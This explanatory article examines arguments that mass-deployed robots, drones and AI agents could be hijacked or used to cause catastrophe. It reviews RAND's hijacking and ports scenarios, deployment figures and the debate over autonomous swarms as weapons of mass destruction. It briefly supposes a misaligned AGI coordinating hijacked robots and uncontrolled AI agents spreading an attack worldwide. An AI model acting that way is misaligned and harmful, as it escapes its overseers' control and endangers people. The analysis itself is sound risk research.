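# Catastrophic misuse of mass-deployed robots and AI systems

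## The argument and the machines it is about

Writers on security and AI risk have discussed the catastrophic misuse of mass-deployed robots and AI systems since at least 2018. They worry that a person, a group or a government could use a very large number of machines to cause harm at the same moment, and that the combined damage might threaten the global order, meaning the arrangement of states, trade and restraint on force that keeps large-scale violence and collapse in check. The machines include factory and household robots, driverless taxis, drones, and software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by using computers and online services. Some of these machines are weapons, but most do ordinary work.

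Mass deployment means that so many similar machines are present that their combined effect matters more than that of any single one. If one delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, an insurer can deal with it. The argument is about cases that would require a national government to respond, such as a hundred thousand delivery robots knocking over pedestrians within an hour.

### Five premises

The argument comes in several versions, but they have the same skeleton:

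1. Companies, governments and households deploy many capable machines.
2. Those machines share control points. A control point is a server, update channel, key or person through which someone can command a whole fleet, and a fleet is many machines with a common maker, common software or a common control service.
3. A hostile actor gains command of a fleet in this way, or already holds it.
4. Acting simultaneously, the machines do more harm than responders can contain.
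5. That harm is enough to break the global order.

A census can settle the premise about numbers if it also records what the machines can do, since a million machines that can only clean carpets add little to the danger. Whether control points exist is an engineering question, and the answer differs by maker. The record of past hijacks provides evidence on hostile command. Containment depends on how fast the damage arrives and how fast police, hospitals, fire crews and engineers can deal with it. It therefore matters a great deal whether the damage happens all at once, because a city that copes with a thousand car crashes spread over a month may not cope with a thousand in an hour.

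The premise about the global order is the hardest to test because no attack with robots has come close to disrupting that order. Much also depends on the threshold for a global catastrophe. The term refers to harm on a worldwide scale, but some writers set the threshold by deaths and others by the loss of order, so it means little unless the writer specifies which is meant.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. As an illustration, someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). At 50% each, the conclusion has about a 3% chance. A careful reader can therefore find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

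### Misuse, accident and structural risk

Misuse is harm that a person or group intentionally uses the system to cause. An accident is harm that no person intended, whether it comes from a fault, an operator's error or the system's own unwanted behaviour. An attack on people by an AI system acting against its makers' wishes would therefore count as an accident. Structural risk is harm that results from how many actors respond to one another, though none of them intends it. For example, rival firms might each cut safety work to keep up with the others. Two armies might field autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one, and a skirmish might escalate before any commander could stop it.

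*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) has much the same scope. It considers only cases in which someone deploys or compromises an AI system to undermine another party's security. It leaves unintended harm to the field of AI safety. It also excludes what it calls system-level threats, such as a race to the bottom on safety, though it describes them as real and urgent.

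Common-mode failure, in which many machines fail at once from one shared cause, can be accidental or deliberate. A botched software update can stop every car in a fleet, and so can a bad update sent by an intruder. Such accidents are therefore good evidence that control points exist. They are weaker evidence that an attacker could command the machines, because stopping ten thousand machines is much easier than making them carry out a plan.

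A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with one another. The drones in a light show act at the same time, but they are not a swarm, because each flies a path that a programmer fixed beforehand. Numbers alone may be enough against scattered, undefended targets. Coordination helps a great deal against anything that moves or fights back, but it is harder to achieve. Brundage and colleagues listed the two separately, with one person launching many armed drones under the scale of attacks and networks of robots cooperating at machine speed under swarming.

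### Hijacking, building and owning

A single person or group can gain control of many machines in three ways. An attacker can hijack machines that belong to someone else, or can build or buy machines for the purpose. Or whoever is in command can own the machines lawfully from the start, as a government owns its army's drones.

Which premises matter most depends on whether someone hijacks robots or builds them. A hijacker's success depends almost entirely on whether control points exist and whether an outsider can seize them. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, examines this possibility and excludes war robots that a state builds for itself. A builder controls its robots from the start but must pay for every one. For a builder, the robots already at work in homes and factories matter only indirectly, because a large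 civilian industry makes parts and factory capacity available. Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports a similar argument by Andreas Urbanski, who has worked in military hardware production at Airbus, that combat robots rely on the same manufacturing base as other robots, including the same batteries, sensors and actuators.

A lawful owner already commands the machines and does not need to hijack any or buy more, so the remaining question is who or what restrains the owner. Even a conclusive argument against the hijacking scenario would not rule out misuse by someone who buys machines or already owns them. Much the same is true of software agents. An attacker could take over other people's agents, run copies of a freely downloadable model, or be the company that operates the agents.

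### The 2018 report and what has changed since

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its twenty-six authors came from universities, think tanks, civil-society groups and companies, including OpenAI. The paper covers only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years.

Brundage and colleagues start from two properties of AI systems. They call a system efficient if, once trained, it can do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. An attacker who wants to strike in a hundred places has usually needed people in each one, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plan. Autonomous machines reduce the need for helpers, and the researchers concluded that individuals and small groups could do more damage than before. They also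 expected some people to become more willing to attack, since a machine puts distance between attacker and victim and makes the attack harder to trace.

They also argued that autonomy makes possible some attacks that people could not carry out by hand. A team of humans could not choose the flight path of every drone in a swarm, and an operator cannot steer a machine if an enemy has jammed its radio link.

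The paper also describes the idea of a control point, though not under that name. If one central server runs many robots, or if many robots with identical AI meet the same stimulus, a single attack could make them fail together. The paper's worst case is an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, causing friendly fire or the targeting of civilians on a large scale.

These claims about machines, control points and command concern how much damage one person or a small group can do, which is still far from the breakdown of the global order. The paper presented its scenarios as illustrations and warned that some might never happen. It also noted that much of robotics had advanced far less over the previous decade than fields such as image recognition.

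War has changed most since then. Vision of Humanity counts 364 drone strike events worldwide in 2018 and more than 42,000 in 2025. Ukraine's Saker Scout drones can continue an attack on their own after losing the satellite or radio signal, the situation the 2018 authors had in mind when they wrote about jamming. In one demonstration, a single operator controlled more than 200 autonomous drones.

Autonomy, then, has now been shown to multiply what one operator can direct. A demonstration cannot show how 200 drones would fare against a prepared defender. The growth in strikes also seems to come largely from armies at war, so it is good evidence about what states can build and own, but much weaker evidence about lone attackers or hijackers. Robots for everyday work have lagged behind. According to the Stanford findings that Vision of Humanity cites, AI-powered robots still fail at nine in ten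 everyday tasks.

### How many machines there are

Deployment figures are easy to misread because some count the machines in service at one time, while others give a year's sales or a forecast. A hijacker's reach depends on the number in service, while someone who wants to build or buy a force depends more on how many machines factories can make in a year.

The most reliable numbers are for industrial robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the number in operation reached a record 5 million in 2025, up 9% from the previous year and more than double the number seven years earlier. China accounted for 59% of the year's new installations. Antena 3's *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume* (2026), citing the same annual survey, reports 5.08 million robots in service and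 603,000 installed. Since the total grew by only about 420,000, about 180,000 older robots must have dropped out of the count. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

The significance of the five million figure depends on how a robot is defined. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) follows the international standards body ISO, which defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable "multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". In practice, this is usually an arm fixed beside a production line. A hijacker might stop such machines or wreck what they are making, but could not send them anywhere.

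Service robots, which do useful tasks for people or equipment outside the production line, sell in far larger numbers. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of almost 250,000 professional machines in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics, and almost 34.2 million consumer robots, mainly for the home. These figures count robots sold during the year, not the total in use. They come from a sample of 238 suppliers, which the federation does not scale up to the whole industry, so the true totals are probably higher. The sample also changes from year to year, so the growth rates call for some caution.

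Humanoids receive much of the attention because a machine with legs and hands could, in principle, act almost anywhere a person can. The counts also disagree most on humanoids. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) uses figures from the research firm Counterpoint, while WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) uses figures from a rival firm, Smart Analytics Global. 世界新聞網's *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量 研究報告：前5強都中企* (2026) gives a third count, published by a Chinese industry group, and Antena 3 reports forecasts from Bank of America.

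| Origin of the figure | Shipped, January to June 2026 | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterpoint, in The Standard | over 22,000 | over 50,000 | none given |
| Smart Analytics Global, in WAM | about 19,100 | about 60,000 | 500,000 |
| Chinese industry group, in 世界新聞網 | over 40,000, Chinese makers only | none given | none given |
| Bank of America, in Antena 3 | none given | 90,000 | 1.2 million |

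Part of the spread probably comes from disagreement about what counts as a humanoid. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, objects to its rival Agibot counting robots with a human-like torso on wheels, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). The International Federation of Robotics is stricter still, counting only humanoids taller than 140 cm and intended for commercial or professional work beyond research and entertainment. Its total for 2025 is about 7,000, while Counterpoint's growth rate implies about 16,000.

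The most recent count, again from Counterpoint, is more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months (IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026). Adding the 16,000 implied for 2025 gives roughly 54,000 in under two years, or about one for every hundred industrial robots. Counterpoint's forecast for 2026 now looks safe, since it requires only another 12,000 shipments in the last quarter. Bank of America's forecast would require 52,000 in that quarter on the same count, more than three times the third-quarter figure.

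Few of these humanoids do anything like general labour. Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026, reported by El Diario Web, puts 33.6% in entertainment and 27% in research and data production, against 12.8% in manufacturing and 4.9% in logistics. Smart Analytics Global assigns more than 70% to "industrial and commercial" uses, but that category may well include robots that greet visitors at theme parks. Factory and warehouse work was still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter, according to IT之家, and the International Federation of Robotics notes that current applications often need a remote human operator. The premise of many capable machines therefore does not yet hold for humanoids. But the industry is concentrated, and five makers accounted for 85% of third-quarter shipments. If their robots do share control points, a handful of fleets would cover most of the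 machines.

Robotaxis are fewer but closer to what the argument describes, because one company runs the cars, the software and the service. Waymo, the American market leader, had about 3,000 cars according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026), which relied on December 2025 filings to the US road-safety regulator. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) put the fleet at roughly 4,000 by October 2026. Unnamed people told the news site Semafor that Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Meeting the first target would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. These figures do not include Chinese operators such as Pony.ai and WeRide.

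Drones already meet the premise about numbers. Ukraine alone produced nearly five million in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity. The number in service at any one time must be much smaller, because the war uses drones up quickly. But output matters more for an actor who can build or buy drones, and Ukraine's output shows that a country under attack can make millions of small drones a year.

The available number for AI systems without bodies is older and less apt. Statista, a market-data company whose figures Vermeer and colleagues use, reported that more than 300 million people used AI tools every month in 2024 and forecast that the number would double by 2028. The number of users is a poor guide to the number of software agents, since one person can start many agents or none.

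## The view that civilian robots could be hijacked in large numbers

The central claim of *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, by Vermeer and colleagues, is that an adversary may need only one software update to turn millions of civilian robots, such as driverless cars, delivery drones and household robots, against the United States. Vermeer and colleagues count users of AI tools alongside robots because they think of AI as a brain that could one day control robots as its arms and legs.

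They project far more mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones than US federal personnel, civilian and military combined, and argue that officials would be badly outnumbered if an adversary took control. This comparison is weak evidence, because a camera drone can't fight like a soldier, and nobody would have to fight the robots one by one if someone could switch off the whole fleet. The case depends much more on how an adversary could take control and what the robots could then do.

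### How one flaw could become an attack

A robot is a cyber-physical system, which means that its software controls something that can move, push or carry. An intruder can therefore move the robot as well as steal or destroy data, as they could on an office computer. Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues made this point in *Robot Hazards* (2018), and complained that makers were rushing robots to market with as little thought for security as computer firms had shown before the 1990s. They worked for Alias Robotics, a robot-security firm, so they had a commercial interest in raising the alarm, but the flaws are real. *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid security, sorts 39 documented attacks and 35 defences into seven layers, from the hardware up to the robot's interactions with people.

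Vermeer and colleagues at RAND suppose that many robots have the same vulnerability, so an attacker who can get into one can get into all of them and could cause a national emergency. This is plausible for machines that run the same software, and security researchers have found such flaws in small consumer fleets. Vermeer and colleagues do not examine how common these flaws are.

The attacker then has to break into the robots and control them, and both tasks have always needed skilled people. Someone who seized ten thousand household robots could steer only a few by hand, and each would be in a different room. Vermeer and colleagues suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, would do both tasks at whatever scale the attacker wanted. The robots would receive a goal and work out how to achieve it in their own surroundings.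 They compare such a robot to an insider threat, the security term for a trusted employee who turns against an employer, because it would already be inside the home or workplace when the attack began.

The evidence that AI helps attackers break into robots is much stronger than the evidence that it could operate the robots once they are hijacked. According to *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), an AI tool found 38 vulnerabilities in a robot lawnmower, a window-cleaning robot and a powered exoskeleton, which suggests that attackers now need less expertise than before. Operating the robots is harder, because a hijacker is limited by what the best available software can make them do. Today's AI-powered robots fail most everyday tasks for their owners, and they would presumably do no better for a hijacker.

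The last step in the argument is that a more general robot can do more harm if hijacked. A hijacked robot vacuum can do very little, whereas a hijacked humanoid could in principle do most of what a person can do with two hands. Vermeer and colleagues therefore treat each added capability as multiplying both a robot's usefulness and the harm it could do. In the robotics paper *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) take much the same view, arguing that a robot's exposure to attack grows with the number of things it can do. Their support is useful because most of their paper concerns everyday hazards in the home and has little to do with national security.

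### Who could do how much harm

Vermeer and colleagues set three kinds of attacker against four levels of harm. The entries below shorten theirs.

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile states | Stalking or threatening leaders, officials and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency by people, AI and robots | General warfare by people, AI and robots |
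| Organised groups | Stalking or threatening rival groups | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Individuals | Stalking, extortion | Lone or sporadic assaults | One mass-casualty event | No entry |

The damage levels have no numerical thresholds for deaths or financial losses. One mass-casualty event counts as considerable damage and several count as catastrophic, so "catastrophic" here includes harm far smaller than a global catastrophe by any usual threshold. An organised group could cause the damage described in the last column without disrupting the global order.

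Vermeer and colleagues have no entry for individuals under catastrophic damage, and they don't explain the omission outright. They probably left individuals out because they associate the worst scenarios with "state or state-like actors", who could coordinate attacks in many places at once. A person acting alone would have trouble finding a flaw that the makers had missed, keeping the access secret and planning a campaign.

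But this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the RAND authors' argument. They suppose that AI will take over the skilled work, and they imagine AI agents that hijack robots for hire. If such agents would work for anyone, a lone attacker could buy most of what a state has, which would fit what Brundage and colleagues predicted about individuals in their 2018 report. Perhaps the RAND authors assume that states will always have better AI than private persons, or that defenders' AI will stop the weaker attackers. Either assumption could be true, but they don't argue for them, so the empty cell is best read as a judgement about who has the resources today.

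The text also includes a fourth attacker that is not in the table, a misaligned AGI that coordinates the robots for its own ends. That would be an accident rather than misuse, but fleets with weak security would still be vulnerable to it.

### The ports scenario

The most detailed scenario is a coordinated attack around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Blast, fire or hazardous chemicals would endanger the roughly one million people who live or work in the area. The attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping and remove a significant part of its capacity to refine and distribute petroleum. People would stop trusting robots until engineers had found and fixed the failures behind the attack. If robots had taken over much of the maintenance work, there might also be too few trained people to make repairs quickly.

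That last effect deserves more attention than it gets, because it would prolong the damage without adding to the number of casualties, and it would grow as a country came to rely on robots. A million is the number of people exposed. Vermeer and colleagues do not estimate how many would die, how many robots the attack would need, or how long the ports would stay shut, though a year's closure would do far more damage than a week's.

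Two of the paper's four authors also helped run a tabletop exercise on a similar attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs in which players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

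In all four runs the players wanted to shut down the affected machines but judged the government's ability to do so as poor. They did not know which systems were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They noted that many of the robots might come from foreign makers, whose help they would need. These results are useful evidence on containment, though 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere rather than current or former officials. They are not evidence that such an attack is likely, because the attack had already succeeded when play began.

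The exercise also suggests how a fairly small attack might become a large crisis. When players suspected China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks. A government could hardly do both, and a wrong guess about who was responsible might lead to far more deaths than the 26 the robots caused.

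### Mobility, dexterity and onboard computing

Vermeer and colleagues are most worried about robots that combine mobility, dexterity and enough onboard computing to run an AGI model. Mobility lets a robot reach a target, and dexterity lets it handle tools, doors and controls made for people. With onboard computing, it could keep working after the authorities cut its network connection. Today's common machines lack at least one of the three. For example, a factory arm can be dexterous but is fixed in place, and a robotaxi can't handle objects. Humanoid robots are the most likely to combine all three, but few do general work yet.

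Sinha and colleagues point out that many of the large AI models behind general-purpose robots do not fit on the robot and have to run in the cloud, on remote servers. A hijacker who seized such a service could control the whole fleet from one place, even if the robots had no powerful computers of their own, but the operator could stop every robot by shutting the service down. The RAND paper suggests giving robots no more computing power than their tasks require, which would make a hijacked robot easier to cut off. If makers responded by moving more computing to the cloud, however, the whole fleet could become easier to seize at once.

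### Dependence on Chinese makers

Vermeer and colleagues argue that the danger would grow if Chinese firms became the main suppliers of robots to the United States, because China might then be able to use the robots for espionage, sabotage or physical attack on a large scale. This would be easier than the general case in one respect. The manufacturer already sends updates to its robots, so the Chinese government would only have to compel or persuade the company, rather than find a flaw or break in. Running the robots afterwards would be just as hard as in the general case.

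Market figures are consistent with this concern. Chinese firms made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). Agibot and Unitree alone shipped about three quarters of the total, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports almost the same share for them. A House subcommittee held a hearing in March 2026 on the security risks of Unitree and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to Robbins's (2026) testimony for a separate hearing on robotics.

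However, these are shares of world shipments, and some of the machines never leave China. Counterpoint Research notes that one of Agibot's main product lines is popular with Chinese firms that rent out robots for entertainment. Based on these figures, Chinese companies would probably supply American buyers if they wanted large numbers of humanoids today, but the figures do not show that the United States already depends on Chinese robots. Its leading robotaxi operator, Waymo, is American.

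### The pyramid and its price

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies as a pyramid. Safe design is at the base. A robot should cope with damage and software faults, and if it can no longer work, it should go somewhere harmless and wait there. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. Law is at the top, to deal with anyone who does not follow good design principles voluntarily. It includes liability for makers, compulsory standards and bans on the most dangerous combinations of features.

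Their examples of possible rules include keeping AGI out of the software that controls mobile robots, limiting robots' speed and strength, and allowing updates only over a wire at authorised charging stations. The update rule would make it harder for an outsider to access robots while they are working. It would not stop a hostile maker, or an intruder in the maker's systems, from sending a harmful update through the authorised stations.

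They also suggest that every robot should have an encrypted channel through which authorised people can direct it away from danger. If one authority held the keys for many robots, the channel could itself be used to control them all. The channel would be safer if it could only stop the robots, not steer them.

Another principle, "least functionality", comes from cybersecurity and means giving a system only the functions it needs. A cleaning robot would have no hands unless the job required them, and its maker would have to justify each extra capability. The rules would also depend on the setting. A robot vacuum would need little regulation in a home, but Vermeer and colleagues would keep it out of military command centres and the Oval Office.

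The authors acknowledge that most of the features that make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands also make it worth buying. They find few, if any, ways to restrict combinations of capabilities without hurting the economy, and they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. They also concede that bans are hard to enforce, since a maker can follow the letter of a ban while evading its purpose, and inspectors could not easily check millions of machines. If American restrictions weakened American makers, buyers might turn to Chinese ones, which would increase the dependence on China that the authors fear.

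Vermeer and colleagues think that existing good practice for cyber-physical systems could control most of the ordinary risks if companies applied it properly. *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*, a position paper on AI systems with physical bodies, is less confident about existing law and finds the policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles insufficient. The two positions are compatible, since companies can know how to secure a robot without being legally required to do it. Vermeer and colleagues want governments to act early, while designs and standards are still cheap to change. This is probably their best argument for the less costly measures, since it holds even if the worst attack is unlikely.

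### What the case assumes

The catastrophic scenarios assume AGI that can operate a physical body. Vermeer and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has projected AGI before 2030, that surveys of researchers point to a later date, and that experts have not agreed on one. They also say that many problems remain before large AI models can make robots generally capable. Some of their milder examples don't require AGI, such as an intruder causing traffic jams by disabling driverless cars. A robot insurgency, in which hijacked machines pursue a plan and adapt when people resist, would require something close to AGI.

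Vermeer and colleagues leave out robots that a state builds for war. They also ask policymakers to weigh security against economic loss, but give no probabilities for the attacks they consider. Such probabilities are hard to estimate without a precedent, but policymakers need at least a rough idea of them to make that comparison. Keeping general-purpose robots out of homes might be worth the economic loss if the chance of the ports scenario were one in ten, but it would be very hard to justify if the chance were one in a million.

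## The view that cheap autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction

An attacker who builds or buys weapons does not have to break into a fleet or get ordinary robots to do harm, which are two of the hardest steps in the RAND scenarios. This version of the argument therefore depends heavily on price. Its best-known advocate is the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down activists and politicians. In the film, the drones' maker claims that $25 million worth of them could wipe out half a city.

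Zachary Kallenborn's *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre, reports that the film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. Kallenborn quotes Russell as saying that autonomous weapons automatically become weapons of mass destruction (WMD) "because you can launch as many as you want".

### One person and many deaths

*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (Future of Life Institute, 2020) gives the fullest statement of the reasoning. The Institute defines a WMD as a weapon with which a single person can directly cause many deaths with very little support from others. Guns, tanks and aircraft do not meet this definition, because killing ten times as many people with them takes roughly ten times as many fighters. Remotely piloted drones hardly loosen this limit if each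 one needs its own pilot. Drones that find and attack people by themselves remove it, because one person can release ten thousand of them.

The Institute applies this argument only to weapons aimed at people. It worries less about weapons that attack crewed military vehicles and bases, since their victims are much less likely to be civilians. It does not want a general ban on automatic missile defences.

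The argument is sound for using the weapons but weaker for producing them. People still have to design the drones, test the software and run the factory, and a secret programme of that size would employ many people who might reveal it. Nuclear weapons also take many people to produce, but only a small crew to launch. Autonomy moves the labour from the battlefield to the factory, where workers may finish it years before anyone decides to attack. If such drones were sold openly, an attacker could buy them without needing a factory.

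### The $400 calculation

The Institute supposes that mass production could bring the price of a small lethal drone down to $100. It doubles the cost to allow for delivery and assumes that half the drones kill someone. An attacker would then need two drones for each death, at $200 apiece, which makes $400 a death and $40 million for 100,000 deaths. In general:

cost per death = (price of one drone × delivery multiplier) ÷ share of drones that kill

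The table changes the assumptions one at a time, and then changes two together.

| Assumptions | Drones needed for 100,000 deaths | Cost per death | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Institute's ($100, cost doubled, 50% success) | 200,000 | $400 | $40 million |
| Price falls to $50 | 200,000 | $200 | $20 million |
| Price rises to $500 | 200,000 | $2,000 | $200 million |
| Delivery multiplies the cost by five | 200,000 | $1,000 | $100 million |
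| 25% success | 400,000 | $800 | $80 million |
| 5% success | 2 million | $4,000 | $400 million |
| Price of $2,000 and 5% success | 2 million | $80,000 | $8 billion |

Some of these values have a basis in current wars. Felix Choussat (2026), who studies military technology at the Center for AI Safety, says that a small attack drone costs about $500 and that three-quarters of the drones of some types never reach their targets. He expects a drone that could search a building by itself to cost thousands of dollars, possibly less. The 5% success rate and the larger delivery cost are only illustrations.

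The success rate is the key assumption because it could plausibly fall to a few per cent, and the lower it is, the more drones and money the attacker needs. At 5%, the attacker needs two million drones, about two-fifths of what Ukraine made in 2025.

The rate would also change during an attack. A commenter on the Institute's post objected that cheap small drones have very little range, that few people are outdoors at any given time, and that warnings would soon spread by phone. Later drones would find more people indoors, so the last thousand deaths would cost more than the first thousand. But Choussat expects the aftermath to be worse than the first attack, because survivors could not safely go out for food or medical care and relief workers could not get in. The $400 figure leaves out those later deaths, and counting them would lower it.

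The Institute compares its result with a nuclear strike. It cites an estimate that a 100-kiloton bomb on downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people and injure 400,000, and it puts the price of a warhead at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. A $100 million warhead would therefore cost $500 per death, close to the figure for drones. An attacker using drones also avoids the billions that a country must spend to develop a nuclear weapon. In the last row of the table, however, the drones would cost as much as a nuclear programme, and a good defence might stop them.

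A hundred thousand deaths would be one of the worst massacres in history, but not a global catastrophe if that term means the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. At the Institute's rate, killing that many people would take 1.6 billion drones costing $320 billion, which only a very large state could attempt. The calculation therefore supports the claim that drones could destroy a city much more strongly than the claim that they could cause worldwide collapse. The Institute worries most that autonomous weapons could start a war between major powers.

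### Kallenborn's two criteria

Kallenborn's claim is narrower than Russell's. He classes as WMD only armed drone swarms that are fully autonomous, meaning the drones move and choose targets by themselves. His reasons are that a swarm's owner can add drones until the harm passes any threshold for mass casualties, and that the drones cannot adequately tell civilians from soldiers.

Kallenborn proposes two criteria because he finds the existing definitions unusable. The researcher Seth Carus counted twenty within the US government alone. Some list only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so nothing new can qualify. Others go by the number of deaths, which would make the airliners of 11 September 2001 WMD. A United Nations definition from 1946 allows for future weapons if their destructive effect is comparable to that of the atomic bomb or of lethal chemical and biological weapons. Kallenborn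 rejects it because an assassin once killed a single man with the toxin ricin, and by that standard a handgun would qualify. This objection seems a little strained, since the diplomats of 1946 were presumably thinking of gas attacks on armies and cities.

Kallenborn, in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, cites the chip maker Intel as evidence of scalability. Intel flew 100 drones at once in a light show in 2016 and 2,018 two years later. Such shows are good evidence that a small team can launch thousands of drones, but hardly any that the drones could find people who are moving or hiding. Kallenborn concedes that the harm would depend heavily on the defences.

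Kallenborn also expects non-state groups to struggle with the communication between drones that a swarm requires. But an attack on scattered civilians may not need a swarm, and he accepts that any autonomous weapon able to cause mass casualties could qualify as a WMD.

The criterion about civilians is more doubtful. Kallenborn shows well how hard it is for a machine to identify lawful targets. An enemy soldier in uniform is a lawful target unless he is too badly hurt to fight, and a machine must also tell a rake from a rifle when leaves or smoke hide half of the object. In 2020 he thought reliable discrimination might require near-human AI, which he considered unlikely in the near future, if ever. AI has improved enormously since then, although Choussat wrote in July 2026 that telling friend from enemy on a battlefield still takes a human.

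If engineers solved this problem, however, a government could give its drones the faces of 100,000 members of an ethnic minority, and the drones would kill only those people. By Kallenborn's second criterion, inability to discriminate, the weapon would no longer be a WMD, even though its precision would make it more useful for genocide. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar point about biology. A germ engineered to attack only people with certain genetic markers would almost certainly still count as a WMD, and might cause even more concern than an ordinary one. Inability to discriminate is a strong reason to think that today's autonomous weapons would break the laws of war, but a weapon can be a WMD without it. The Institute's test, which is how many people are needed to carry out the killing, distinguishes drones from artillery without relying on this criterion.

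The Institute goes further and argues that weapons that discriminate well between targets are more likely to be used, because attackers who can select their victims may feel fewer qualms and can take territory with its buildings intact. The commenter on its post replied that states go to war over national interests, and that there is no historical evidence that more precise weapons make them much more willing to fight. This reply is reasonable for wars between states but weaker for massacres and assassinations, where the killers already know whom they want dead and the victims are protected partly by being hard to find.

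The label has some practical consequences. Kallenborn notes that treaties already ban WMD from the seabed and outer space without defining the term, so autonomous swarms would fall under those bans if states accepted his classification. He also cites a 2012 poll in which 17% of Americans supported military involvement in Syria, but 63% said they would support it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its own people. Calling drones WMD is far from certain to provoke the same reaction, since the horror of gas is much older than the term.

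### Could such weapons threaten humanity?

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), Alexey Turchin starts from a deliberately crude model that leaves out defences and attackers' motives. He assumes ten billion people and one $30 drone for each of them, which comes to $300 billion. At the time, $30 was about the lowest price for a small drone with a camera. Turchin thinks a superpower would spend at most about $100 billion on such a weapon, so the price would have to fall to $10 per drone. He considers even $1 within reach.

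These figures assume that every drone kills someone and that delivery is free. With the Institute's allowances for failure and delivery, killing ten billion people would cost $400 billion at $10 a drone. The price would have to fall to $2.50 a drone to meet Turchin's limit.

Price is only one of his conditions. He takes the common objections to the idea and turns each into something that would have to be true before drones could threaten everyone:

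- Drones, or the craft that carry them, can travel more than a thousand kilometres.
- Defences fall behind.
- An arms race, a world war or some similar pressure leads states to build enormous stocks and to use them on civilians, or a hacker or a mistaken order sets the stocks loose.
- AI far more capable than people arrives late, because otherwise it would come before the drones and be the greater danger.

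Turchin puts the chance of human extinction from drone swarms at about 1%. He gives no derivation or time period, so the figure is best treated as a rough judgement. His expectation that technology could allow tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s already looks too high. Ukraine produced nearly five million drones in 2025, and its output would have to grow two-thousandfold to reach even ten billion a year.

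The sequence of events that Turchin says could lead to extinction also includes an accidental command that sends a huge stockpile of drones against all humans, which would not be misuse. Deliberate extinction would require someone who wanted everybody dead and chose to use drones, although Turchin says that biological weapons might be thousands of times cheaper.

Turchin finds it much more likely that drones would add to the destruction in a world war. Nuclear weapons would destroy cities and bunkers, disease would reach remote populations, and drones would kill people who were scattered or lightly protected. If drones killed nine people in ten, he would call it a global catastrophe but expect humanity to survive. The world war scenario is more believable than extinction by drones alone, but its main cause is the war, so a government that wanted to reduce the danger would do better to prevent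 the war than to count drones.

### Why indiscriminate attack may come first

Armies still rely on human pilots for most small attack drones and usually leave only the last stretch of the flight to software. Choussat argues that this does not mean autonomous mass killing is a long way off, because a massacre needs less autonomy than a battle does.

On a battlefield, a drone has to recognise camouflaged friendly forces, ignore decoys, get past prepared enemy defences and find the weak point of an armoured vehicle. An attacker who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately needs almost none of these abilities. Choussat cites Ukraine's Azov brigade as saying that anyone indifferent to civilians can hit whatever moves. Drones have been able to map the inside of buildings and find people since at least 2022, and soldiers use them to locate hostages. These drones typically cost tens of thousands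 of dollars, but Choussat expects much cheaper versions within years, if they do not exist already.

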